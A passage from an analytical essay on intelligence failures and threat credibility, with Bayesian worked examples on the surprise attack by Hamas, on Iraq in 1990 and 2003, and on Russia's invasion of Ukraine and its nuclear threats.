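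That result depends heavily on two assumptions. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent under each hypothesis, but fighters who hold a realistic rehearsal will probably test their SIM cards too. If the cards' ratio is 1.5 instead of 4, the chance rises only to 27%. The other assumption, in the second column heading, is that Hamas would hide its preparations. An analyst who considered only an attacker that makes no effort to hide might give such a group just a 20% chance of staying out of the fights with Islamic Jihad. The result would then be 20%, even with the cards' ratio back at 4.

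Marking each item with a tick or a cross might have made things worse. A deterred army still trains, plans and tests its equipment, so someone could have marked all six items as consistent with calm if they wanted to.

Hanauer and Connell list the failure to use structured techniques like this as one reason Israel was surprised. Trials of the method give little reason to think it would have prevented the surprise. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants without experience in intelligence analysis.

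Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known statistical answer and randomly assigned them to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or not. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported that analysts using the method were better at judging which information was useful, but those who had not learned it were slightly more accurate overall. Correcting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

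These short exercises with artificial problems don't test whether the method helps a real agency notice a hypothesis that everyone has dismissed, which was the difficulty in 1973 and 2023. In September 2023 Israel's army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas. Ynet reports that at the end of the month the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, was pragmatic and did not want escalation.

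### Intentions or capability

The military's inquiry blamed both a misreading of Hamas's intentions and an underestimate of its capabilities. Israelis still argue about which did more damage.

The argument that Israel misjudged Hamas's intentions rests mainly on the night before the attack. Goldenberg reports that officers saw signs of trouble, but their belief that Hamas did not want war discouraged them from taking action that might have stopped the attack. They also had a detailed description of Hamas's capability in Jericho Wall, and their view of its aims gave them a reason to set that description aside.

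An officer who had correctly guessed that Hamas would attack might still have prepared for a much smaller attack. The army's most extreme scenario involved several dozen attackers at six to eight crossing points, but thousands came by more than 60 routes. The barrier was designed to control protests and small infiltrations. Jones and Pinfold say that 32 battalions were in the West Bank on the morning of the attack and only two were around Gaza. An alert at midnight would have saved many lives, but the army could not have rebuilt the defences by dawn.

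The two errors also multiplied each other. Suppose planners expected a 1% chance of an attack that would kill 50 people, for an expected loss of 0.5 lives. Correcting only the chance, to 20%, raises the expected loss to 10 lives. Correcting only the death toll, to 1,200, raises it to 12, and correcting both raises it to 240. Officers who doubted that Hamas wanted war had little reason to study how large a war it could start, and those who thought it could manage only a raid had less reason to ask whether it wanted a war.

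The army has since given more weight to what its enemies are able to do. It now says it must not let threats develop on the border and must always be ready for a surprise war. This protects it against another wrong guess about motives, but it is expensive and gives neighbours who do want calm more to fear.

No independent state inquiry has settled the question. The army declared its own inquiries finished on 4 October 2026. In February, Ynet expected a separate panel on Jericho Wall, led by the retired general Roni Numa, to report within weeks, but its findings were still preliminary in July. That month, Numa said that Hamas's plans had lain "at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*. His panel cannot examine political leaders. Karmel's *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* describes a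 bill to create a commission that could examine them. The bill passed a preliminary vote by 65 to 50 in November.

Ynet reports that Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who turned the idea of the invasion into a detailed plan, opposed carrying it out. He too argued from motive, saying that Israel's response would devastate Gaza and bring about the collapse of Hamas. By February 2025, according to NPR, the war had killed more than 48,000 Palestinians. An Israeli analyst who reasoned that the attack would ruin Hamas would have agreed with Saad. Sinwar and Deif did not, and Saad lost his post as head of operations.

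## Iraq in 1990 and 2003

The US government misjudged Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, twice, first underestimating the threat he posed and then overestimating it. In July 1990 most officials thought he had sent his army to Kuwait's border only to frighten the Kuwaitis, but he invaded. In 2002 they thought he was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but he had destroyed them in 1991.

### Pressure on Kuwait

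Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 deep in debt, partly to Kuwait. In July 1990 Saddam demanded that Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates cut their oil production to raise the price to $20 a barrel. Al-Monitor (2015) recounts that he accused both of stealing from Iraq by exceeding their quotas, and that the CIA saw his elite Republican Guard gathering near Kuwait. By 25 July he had mobilized more than 100,000 troops.

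Most US officials concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted money. They reasoned that threatening Kuwait might get him higher oil prices and cancelled debts, while invading it would turn other governments against him. They also believed that Arab states did not attack one another. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997) reports that as late as 31 July 1990, King Hussein of Jordan and President Mubarak of Egypt told Washington that Saddam was only blustering. The Mossad thought he was making threatening speeches about Israel to deter an Israeli attack.

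James Baker, the US secretary of state, later wrote of Saddam Hussein that "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have foreseen a full-scale invasion of Kuwait. Baker was right that the invasion was against Saddam's interests, since a US-led coalition drove Iraq out within seven months and UN sanctions ruined Iraq's economy. But before the invasion, Saddam had warned April Glaspie, the US ambassador, that if the United States publicly humiliated Iraq, it would respond "however illogical and self-destructive that would prove".

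At the same meeting, on 25 July, Glaspie told Saddam that "we have no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts", according to MERIP's *Washington Watch* (1991). ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016) says many people later blamed her for allowing or even encouraging the invasion, although she had repeated the US policy that countries should settle border disputes peacefully. Her remark was a polite refusal to take sides if Saddam was haggling over oil, but he might have taken it as permission if he was already planning to invade.

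Two analysts expected an invasion. Charles Allen, the CIA's national intelligence officer for warning, predicted it a week ahead. He later told Mitzel that Iraq had sent far more troops than it needed to seize Kuwait's share of the Rumaila oilfield, so a limited land grab didn't explain the build-up. Pat Lang of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote on 30 July that the force was "disproportionate to the task at hand, if it is to bluff", and concluded that Saddam meant to use it. Bob Woodward quotes Lang's message in *The Commanders*.

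Lang's argument assumes that a bluffer sends no more troops than he needs, but a bluffer also wants people to believe him. Suppose Iraq had a 90% chance of sending a force that large if it meant to invade and a 30% chance if it was bluffing. The size of the force would then raise the estimated probability of an invasion from 20% to 43%. That would be enough for an urgent warning, but a bluff would still be more likely.

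General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered Lang's message a personal assessment that added no hard information. He noted that Iraq still lacked the munitions and communications for an attack and had no aircraft in place to support one. This was a sensible test, because a bluffer has less reason to bring up ammunition than tanks. But an army can fill such gaps in a day or two, so the gaps on 30 July were weak evidence against an invasion on 2 August, when Iraq did invade.

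Iraq's response to concessions was another clue to Saddam's motive. In July, Kuwait and the Emirates agreed to cut oil production, and the Arab oil exporters agreed to raise the price by two dollars a barrel, but Iraqi leaders and newspapers kept denouncing Kuwait. Saddam might have wanted more than money, or he might have kept up the pressure because it was working and he still hoped to have Iraq's debts cancelled. Mitzel argues that Iraq's public statements should have made an invasion look nearly certain by 17 July. That is too strong, because he chose the statements knowing what happened next, and an extortionist would have made many of them too.

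Saddam's motives are still debated. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) describes his fear of unchecked American power as the Soviet Union declined. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of American weapons investigator Charles Duelfer's 2004 report, says Saddam had believed the United States was out to get him since the Iran-Contra affair, in which Washington secretly sold missiles to Iran. A ruler who expects American hostility whatever he does has less to lose by provoking it. Officials who considered only oil and debt would have missed this.

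### What Iraq seemed to be hiding

After the 1991 Gulf War, US intelligence learned that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than almost anyone had expected. Analysts had underestimated Saddam twice in a year, and they didn't want to do it again.

The UN would lift sanctions only if Iraq disarmed. Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but concealed its biological and nuclear programmes. The inspections were more thorough than Saddam had expected, and in July 1991 he ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq destroyed them secretly and did not document it, so it later had trouble proving that they were gone. It continued to obstruct the inspectors and ended its cooperation in 1998.

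Analysts reasoned that a government with nothing to hide would have let the inspectors work and got the sanctions lifted. A similar argument had failed in 1990. In both cases, observers assumed that Saddam would not do himself great harm without a good reason, and that they knew what would count as a good reason.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which Duelfer later led, searched the country and found no stockpile of biological weapons, no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons, and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

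In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, examined the failure. Its *Case Study* of Iraq accepts that it was reasonable to hypothesize that Iraq had hidden weapons, but says the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Iraq was trying to buy some high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996, but when Iraq said the new ones were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story.

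Analysts also inferred Iraq's aim from a purchasing agent's order. The agent had ordered autopilots for small drones and mapping software that covered the 50 American states. The October estimate said this strongly suggested that Iraq was investigating ways to attack the United States. The agent said he had included the software because he didn't understand the package and didn't want to leave out a part that the rest might need. A CIA analyst first concluded that he was lying, then found that an earlier version of the supplier's website had offered the software as he described. Doubts about the inference reached the CIA's director too late to change the estimate.

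Britain's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Committee of Privy Counsellors, 2004), led by Lord Butler, criticized over-reliance on questionable human sources, according to the Arms Control Association. It also found that the government's public dossier may have left readers with the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence" than existed (PBS, 2004).

### Other reasons to obstruct inspectors

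Like the lorry driver's turn, Iraq's obstruction fitted several aims, and at least three of them did not require any weapons.

Saddam may have wanted Iran to think he still had weapons of mass destruction. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s. Any inspection thorough enough to convince the United States that he had none would also have revealed this to Iran.

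Saddam may have obstructed inspectors to protect himself. They wanted access to palaces and security offices, and he feared assassination so much that he had a laboratory to test his food. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2004) relays an unnamed officer's claim that after 1995 Iraq blocked inspectors only when it saw a direct threat to the president. The claim is weak evidence, but such a pattern would suggest that he was protecting himself rather than hiding weapons. US intelligence had recognized before the war that Iraq would obstruct inspections that might weaken its security apparatus, as well as those that might find weapons.

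Saddam's officials may also have been too frightened or disorganized to cooperate. Duelfer's investigators reported that ministers never contradicted him in meetings, and one former minister said that doing so "would be suicide". Taha Yasin Ramadan, the vice president who managed the inspections, told the investigators that in 2002 Saddam put his son Qusay on the committee that dealt with the UN because he thought the committee had conceded too much. Officials who saw this had good reason to be careful about helping inspectors.

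The table uses made-up numbers to show how little obstruction helps to distinguish between these explanations. Several of the explanations could have been true at once, so each row stands for the main reason for Iraq's behaviour.

| Main explanation | Probability before considering obstruction | Chance of years of obstruction | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq has weapons to hide | 60% | 90% | 71% |
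| It has none but wants Iran to be unsure | 10% | 70% | 9% |
| It has none but is protecting Saddam's security | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| It has none but its officials are afraid or disorganized | 10% | 70% | 9% |
| It has none and nothing stops it cooperating | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Years of obstruction raise the probability that Iraq has weapons from 60% to only 71%. But if an analyst assumes that an Iraq without weapons would have no reason to obstruct, he puts the whole 40% probability of no weapons in the last row, and the same obstruction raises his estimate to 96%.

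The WMD Commission found that in 12 years the US agencies had produced no analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. A senior intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish that idea even as a "red team" exercise. The CIA's 2006 review faulted its analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism" (National Security Archive, 2012). The review also concluded that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate.

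Even with every row in the table, weapons are still the most likely explanation. Robert Jervis, a political scientist and longtime CIA consultant, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that Iraq's behaviour made weapons the most sensible assumption. The WMD Commission also thought better analysis would probably still have favoured weapons, but with less confidence and a clearer warning that the evidence was thin.

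Jervis and the commission both reject political pressure as the explanation. Jervis points out that the CIA refused to support the White House's claims about links between Saddam and terrorists. If the CIA had been giving in to pressure, it presumably would have supported them. A critic replies in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* that officials choose to resist where they think they can succeed. On that view, the CIA's resistance on terrorism doesn't show that it was free of pressure on weapons.

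### Evidence from the last inspections

Iraq let inspectors return in late 2002. Duelfer later called this a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). Tony Blair, the British prime minister, told Parliament that Saddam let the inspectors in only because 180,000 American and British troops were nearby, according to Hansard (2004), the official record. If Iraq had had weapons, it might still have given in to that threat and trusted its ability to hide them. The decision was therefore only weak evidence that Iraq had no weapons.

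The inspectors' findings were better evidence. Hans Blix, who led them, reported in February 2003 that there was no evidence Iraq still had such weapons or significant programmes, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004). Suppose an analyst starts with a 71% estimate that Iraq had the weapons and thinks the inspectors had an even chance of finding any that existed. Their failure to find any lowers his estimate to 55%. If he thinks Iraq was so good at hiding weapons that the inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding them, his estimate falls only to 69%.

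A search that finds nothing can never raise the probability that Iraq had weapons programmes, however skilfully it might have hidden them. Yet the WMD Commission found that analysts treated contradictory information as further evidence that Iraq was hiding its programmes.

### Ambiguity or disorder

RFE/RL reports that Duelfer's investigators thought Saddam had deliberately left the question of Iraq's weapons open, mainly to deter Iran. They concluded that Iraq did not fully cooperate with inspectors, even when it had nothing incriminating to hide, because effective inspections would have shown Iran how weak Iraq was. This conclusion is supported by Saddam's account after his capture, which the National Security Archive summarizes as a belief that ambiguity about Iraq's weapons was a necessary part of its defence.

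This account is uncertain. The same investigators found that between 1998 and 2003 Iraqi leaders considered Iran a long-term danger rather than an imminent one. Many of the officials they interviewed were prisoners who feared prosecution. Saddam also had a reason to claim that he had planned the confusion, since the alternative was to admit that he couldn't control his own government.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's government struggled to escape sanctions because revealing more about its past programmes was unlikely to end them, and continued denial would not end them either. Iraq faced this problem in 1995, when Hussein Kamil defected and the government released documents it had long concealed. The government meant to show cooperation, but the documents convinced the inspectors that they had been right to suspect Iraq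 of hiding things.

She also emphasizes the principal-agent problem, in which someone who gives an order cannot make sure that others carry it out as he wants. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a summary of a talk she gave, says Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. An official who had lied to the UN on Saddam's behalf, or kept papers he should have handed over, might have feared punishment for admitting it.

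The 1995 order is hard to reconcile with a settled policy of ambiguity, because a leader who wanted the doubts to continue would have no reason to tell his officials to remove them. The order favours Braut-Hegghammer's account for the mid-1990s. Saddam may still have been glad that the doubts worried Iran, and his policy could have changed by 2002. Outside observers would have seen much the same obstruction in either case.

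It is misleading to say, as people often do, that Saddam bluffed about his weapons, because a bluff is a threat. Iraq did not demand anything of the United States and threaten to use the weapons if it refused, and it repeatedly told the United Nations that it had none. If Duelfer's investigators are right, Saddam was bluffing Iran by letting it believe he might answer an invasion with chemical weapons he did not have, and the Americans saw a signal meant for Iran. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, much of the apparent signal came from officials trying to protect themselves.

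Many of Saddam's own commanders were also misled. He told them in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, but some evidently still believed it had kept chemical weapons in reserve.

Saddam may not have realized how strongly his conduct suggested that he still had banned weapons. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he assumed the CIA already knew he had disarmed, he would have seen little danger in acting as if he had not.

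### The cost of the false alarm

Time magazine counts 4,486 American and 318 allied troops killed in the war, along with "untold thousands of Iraqis". Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reported deaths, has documented roughly 200,000 violent deaths of Iraqi civilians since the invasion. That figure includes deaths in the later war against Islamic State, so not all of them resulted directly from the 2003 decision to invade.

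The mistake about Iraq's weapons may not have caused the war. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and terrorism, and the other that it wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, a better estimate of Iraq's weapons might not have prevented the invasion, although the invasion would have been harder to justify in public.

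Blair argued that the danger was real even without stockpiles, because Saddam still intended to have such weapons and would have started again once the troops left or the sanctions eroded. Duelfer's investigators agreed that he wanted to restore the capability after sanctions, but found no formal plan to do so. An intention to rearm some day was a reason to keep watching Iraq, but it did not amount to an immediate danger from stockpiles.

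Iraq is therefore a serious problem for any rule of treating ambiguous dangers as real, such as the "one per cent doctrine" discussed in "Deciding when a mistake would be catastrophic". Such rules are most convincing when the precaution does little harm and can be reversed, as when the plant manager evacuates the town for a night. Nobody could undo the invasion of Iraq after the searches found nothing.

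The governments could have taken precautions short of war. Inspectors were working in Iraq in March 2003, and more time would have given them more chances to find weapons or add to the evidence that there were none. Waiting would have been expensive, because the threat of force had helped get the inspectors in, and maintaining it meant keeping a large army in the Gulf. But the governments could still have changed their minds.

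The rule would also have given Iraq no way to prove its innocence. Iraq had lied for years and had not properly documented the destruction of its weapons, so even its true denials left room for doubt. If governments attack whenever doubt remains, another state in Iraq's position has less reason to disarm, because it may be attacked anyway after giving up the weapons that might have deterred the attack.

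## Russia's threats over Ukraine since 2022

American and British intelligence agencies, which had been wrong about Iraq's weapons, predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine months before it began on 24 February 2022. The French and German services and Ukraine's president doubted until the last days that Russia would invade, although they knew about the Russian army on the border. Since then, governments have had to judge whether Russia would carry out its threats to use nuclear weapons.

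### Who expected the invasion

The best US evidence came from inside the Russian state. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that, according to US officials, US intelligence had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership. The paper also reports that by October 2021 US intelligence thought a major attack was likely. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that the US had probably intercepted messages among Putin's subordinates, because more people had to know the plan each time an order was given.

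The army's preparations also pointed to war. Some units sent to Belarus for an exercise in September stayed there with large stocks of ammunition. Russia then brought in the support units an invasion would need, and medical supplies, including blood. Blood keeps for only a few weeks, so a bluffer has even less reason to send it than to send the munitions that Powell looked for near Kuwait in 1990.

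US officials said in December 2021 that Putin had not decided to invade Ukraine. It was only days before the attack that President Biden said he was "convinced" Putin had made the decision. The dates officials had suggested for an invasion, 20 January and 16 February, both passed without one, so sceptics could point to two apparent false alarms.

French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely too. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defence staff, later said his services thought conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, who was in Ukraine when the invasion started, had reportedly told the CIA's director that it was not going to happen. President Volodymyr Zelensky thought the build-up was psychological pressure. He also had a reason to play it down, since talk of war was damaging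 Ukraine's economy.

The French were right that the war would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023, US officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But Putin had expected to win with few losses. Gustafson and colleagues report that his army had supplies for about four days and that some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. The French needed to know what losses Putin expected, rather than what losses Russia was likely to suffer.

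American analysts also overrated the Russian army and thought Kyiv could easily fall. That mistake may have helped them predict the invasion because, like Putin, they thought Russia could win quickly.

### The threats and their conditions

In his speech announcing the invasion, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces into what he called a special mode of combat duty.

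Putin was more specific on 21 September 2022, after Ukraine had routed his army in the Kharkiv region. He said Russia would use all the weapons it had if anyone threatened its territorial integrity, and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared four more Ukrainian regions to be part of Russia, including land his army did not hold. Anyone who took his threat literally could conclude that Ukraine was already threatening Russia's territorial integrity. In late October, he said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense.

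Russia loosened its formal conditions for using nuclear weapons in November 2024. According to OBOZ.UA (2026), a Ukrainian news site summarizing an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research organisation, the revised doctrine allows a nuclear response if conventional weapons threaten the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or if Russia receives data showing a mass launch of missiles and drones across its border. Such data can be wrong, as in the 1983 missile alarm that a Soviet officer judged to be false, discussed in "Deciding when a mistake would be catastrophic".

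Later that month, according to Novosti Donbassa (2024), Putin said that Russia would use "all" its means of destruction if Ukraine became a nuclear power. In February 2026, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without publishing any evidence, that Britain and France were working to give Ukraine nuclear weapons. Britain and Ukraine denied it. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, threatened both Ukraine and the suppliers. The Bulgarian broadcaster Eurocom (2026) reported him as saying that Russia *would* use tactical nuclear weapons if the technology arrived. The Greek magazine LiFO (2026) reported him as saying that Russia *could* respond with any means, including such weapons, and would strike the suppliers only "if necessary". The threat may have become firmer as people passed it on, as with Zhou Enlai's message in 1950.

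On 23 November 2026 Medvedev published an article in a law journal about when Russia could strike first. NDTV's *Russia's Medvedev Warns Of "Nuclear Attack" As Moscow's Satellite Plans Raise Alarm* (2026) quotes him as including among these cases the massive use of non-nuclear means "that cause catastrophes". Yeni Safak's *Medvedev says Russia has right, in some cases ‘obligation,’ to use nuclear* reports his argument that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations that could permit a strike, but that the war had not yet produced a "direct necessity" for one. This wording lets Russia keep threatening a strike without having to explain why it has not acted.

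Four days earlier, Putin had joined the American and Chinese presidents in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the statement did not mention Ukraine, and that Putin said it would not force countries to comply. The declaration is so vague that it is weak evidence of what he would do, just as an equally vague threat would be.

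### The alarm of autumn 2022

The US government took the danger most seriously in the weeks after Putin's September speech. Bob Woodward wrote in *War* (2024) that intelligence led the White House to put the chance of a nuclear strike in Ukraine at 50%, up from 5% and then 10%. David Sanger of the New York Times reported a CIA estimate that the chance might reach 50% or more if Ukrainian troops broke through Russia's lines and looked as if they might retake Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014.

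These are very different estimates. If the CIA put the chance of such a breakthrough at 20% and saw almost no danger of a strike without one, the overall chance of a strike would be about 10%.

In November Russia withdrew tens of thousands of troops from the city of Kherson and the surrounding area before Ukraine could trap them, and Ukraine did not get near Crimea. Because the breakthrough never happened, later events don't show whether the CIA's conditional estimate was accurate or far too high.

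US officials said throughout that they saw no sign of Russia preparing a nuclear strike. They also saw no significant change in its nuclear forces after Putin's order in February. Western analysts generally believe that Russia stores its short-range warheads away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Openly moving some of these warheads to the front would have been a costly signal (see "China's warning over Korea, 1950").

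Russia apparently moved no nuclear warheads, so a strike within days was unlikely. The lack of movement was much weaker evidence about what Putin would do if his army collapsed, since he could wait to move warheads until a collapse looked close. American officials were also unsure they would notice if Russia moved only a few.

In November 2026, German broadcasters reported that Russia was about to launch a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon, which Russia's embassy in Berlin denied. Such a weapon could destroy other satellites, so even if the report is right, it is weak evidence about whether Russia would carry out a nuclear strike on Ukraine.

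### Crossed lines and limited aid

People who think Russia is bluffing can point to many things Ukraine and its allies have done despite Russia's warnings. Ukraine retook Kherson six weeks after Putin declared it Russian. Western governments sent tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles. Ukrainian troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bombers from Russia's nuclear forces.

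Russia has responded to Western military support for Ukraine with conventional weapons. In November 2024, after Western governments let Ukraine fire Western-supplied long-range missiles into Russia, Russia hit the city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but had none in that strike.

On 17 November 2026, part of the bridge between Russia and Crimea fell into the sea after a Ukrainian attack. LBC's *Landmark bridge linking Russia to occupied Crimea damaged by multiple waves* (2026) describes the bridge as one of Putin's signature projects. Entrevue's *Crimean Bridge Partially Destroyed* reports that his spokesman promised Russia would rebuild it "even better than before", and that Russia claimed to have shot down a record 2,256 Ukrainian drones. If many of those drones crossed the Russian border, the attack arguably met the doctrine's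 condition about mass launches.

The Institute for the Study of War concludes that the Kremlin uses its threats to frighten Western publics and reduce support for Ukraine. The institute also believes that years of Ukrainian strikes inside Russia have not made Russian nuclear use more likely.

Others think the threats have been effective. The Atlantic Council's *Vladimir Putin’s endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness* concludes that they slowed military aid without stopping it. The United States took nearly a year to promise Ukraine tanks and more than two and a half years to let it fire American missiles deep into Russia. NATO countries never sent troops to fight or tried to close Ukraine's airspace to Russian planes. Fear of nuclear war was one reason for this caution, but governments also worried about a conventional war with Russia, their own stocks of weapons and the time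 it would take to train Ukrainians.

These views are compatible, because if NATO stayed out of the war for fear of a nuclear strike, the threat worked even if Putin was bluffing.

The claim that Russia's real conditions were never met challenges the view that its threats were a bluff. Nobody has given Ukraine nuclear weapons or threatened the survival of the Russian state. The loss of Kherson city is harder to reconcile with that claim, since Putin had declared the city Russian and had promised to defend Russian territory with every weapon. His defenders could say that he never meant to include every kilometre, but then outsiders cannot tell which areas the promise covered.

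Warnings from other governments may also have changed Putin's mind. In September 2022 the United States warned Russia privately and publicly of "catastrophic consequences" if it used nuclear weapons, and in November China's president spoke out against their use. If those warnings stopped Putin from ordering a strike, Western governments that concluded he had been bluffing all along, and stopped issuing such warnings, would remove the reason for his restraint.

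The prospect of losing Chinese support and facing an American response might deter Russia from a nuclear strike. Before the invasion, the French wrongly argued that the consequences would deter Russia from invading. The argument is stronger for a nuclear strike, because Putin could imagine that Ukraine would fall in days, but he would find it much harder to imagine that nobody would react to a nuclear explosion. Still, a leader who expects to lose power if his army collapses may accept consequences that would deter him at other times.

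### What an unexecuted threat can prove

Suppose a government has made ten comparable threats, its opponents have defied all of them, and it has carried out none. The rule of succession, which the FAA's case introduced, gives a chance of 1 in 12 that it will carry out the next one. That figure relies on very little data. A standard way to show the uncertainty is to find the highest rate of execution that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none in *n* tests:

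(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten tests, this upper bound is about 26%. Both figures are higher if the opponents met the conditions of only some of the threats.

| Threats tested, out of ten | Rule of succession | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |

The 50% in the last row is the formula's starting assumption, which ten untested threats don't change. An observer would need about 300 tested threats, all empty, to bring the upper bound below 1%.

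Often nobody knows whether a condition was met. Let *r* be the prior that a threat is real and *t* the chance that its condition was met. If the threatener always carries out a real threat once the condition is met, and never before, then

P(real, given that nothing happened) = *r*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *rt*)

An observer might start with a 10% probability that a Russian threat is sincere, meaning that Russia would carry it out if its condition were met. If the condition had an even chance of having been met, years without Russia acting lower that probability to about 5%. If the condition had only one chance in ten of having been met, the probability falls only to about 9%, so the observer has learned almost nothing.

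The ten threats over Ukraine also can't be treated as repeated trials of the same event, because they concern steps of very different size. Putin might ignore the sending of tanks but not the retaking of Crimea. Suppose there are 20 possible steps, each more serious than the last, and a 50% chance that he is bluffing about all of them. If he isn't, exactly one step would trigger a nuclear strike, and each is equally likely to be that one. The first step then carries a 2.5% risk of a strike.

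After 12 safe steps, the probability that he is bluffing has risen from 50% to 71%, but the risk of the next step has also risen, to 3.6%. After 19 safe steps, an observer should be 95% sure that he is bluffing, yet the last step is nearly twice as dangerous as the first. The risk rises because a real line, if there is one, must be on one of the few steps left.

This result depends on how the risk is spread across the steps of escalation. If a leader with a real red line would most likely draw it at an early step, each step taken safely makes the next one safer. In either case, repeating a step Russia has already tolerated is much less dangerous than taking a new one.

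### Which threats get tested

Governments also choose which threats to defy. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, shows how much such choices can distort the record. He reanalysed 58 crises since 1885 in which one state threatened another and a third state, the defender, warned the threatening state to back off. Most scholars had expected these warnings to work best when the defender had strong interests at stake.

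Fearon models a crisis in four steps. The challenger decides whether to threaten, the defender whether to mobilize, the challenger whether to go ahead, and the defender whether to fight. Neither side knows how willing the other is to go to war. A leader who mobilizes and then backs down suffers politically at home, so leaders who would not fight are less likely to mobilize. But the challenger can often see how strong the defender's interests are before the crisis starts. If those interests are strong, only a very determined challenger will start a crisis, and such a challenger is hard to stop with a warning.

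As a hypothetical example of this effect, suppose 100 governments would each like to seize a province. When its protector visibly has little at stake, 50 of them threaten to seize it, and 30 of those back down after the protector mobilizes. When the protector visibly has a lot at stake, only 12 make the threat, and 3 back down. Someone who studied only the crises would find that the protector's warnings worked 60% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second. They might conclude that strong interests make a warning less credible, even though those interests had kept 88 of the 100 governments from making a threat.

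Fearon found that the historical crises mostly fitted his hypotheses, with one variable that did not behave as expected.

Russia issues the warnings over Ukraine, and Western governments decide whether to ignore them. These governments have tended to cross the red lines they thought safest, often in small steps, and to leave the more frightening ones alone. The threats they ignored were therefore probably bluffs more often than the ones they heeded. A government that now crosses a more dangerous line because earlier threats turned out to be empty is abandoning the caution that produced that record.

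Russia also chooses when to make threats. The Atlantic Council interprets Russia's frequent nuclear threats as a sign that its conventional forces are weak. That seems plausible, but weakness would give Russia more reason both to bluff and to use a nuclear weapon, so it does not show whether a threat is a bluff.

### Reputation or present interests

Political scientists disagree about how much a state's past threats should affect belief in its next one. Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states usually try to protect their reputation for honesty. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to make others believe its later threats, so it normally saves threats for issues it would fight over.

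Her argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *V* be what a bluffer wins if the target yields, *p* the chance that it does, and *R* the value of being believed in future. Bluffing pays when

*pV* > (1 − *p*)*R*

If *V* is 10 and the target yields half the time, a state will bluff unless its reputation is worth more than 10. In an experiment by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter, people invested more in their reputations when they expected to play many rounds. A leader who thinks one war will decide his fate may care little whether people believe him in the next dispute. Putin may see the war in Ukraine that way, which would make bluffing more attractive to him. Vague conditions also help a bluffer, because it is hard to catch a bluff when nobody can say whether the condition was met.

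Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders pay little attention to an opponent's record and instead ask whether he has the power to carry out the threat now and enough at stake to want to. His cases include the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961, in which the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave the city and then let the deadlines pass. Press finds that American and British leaders still took Khrushchev's threats more seriously over time, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

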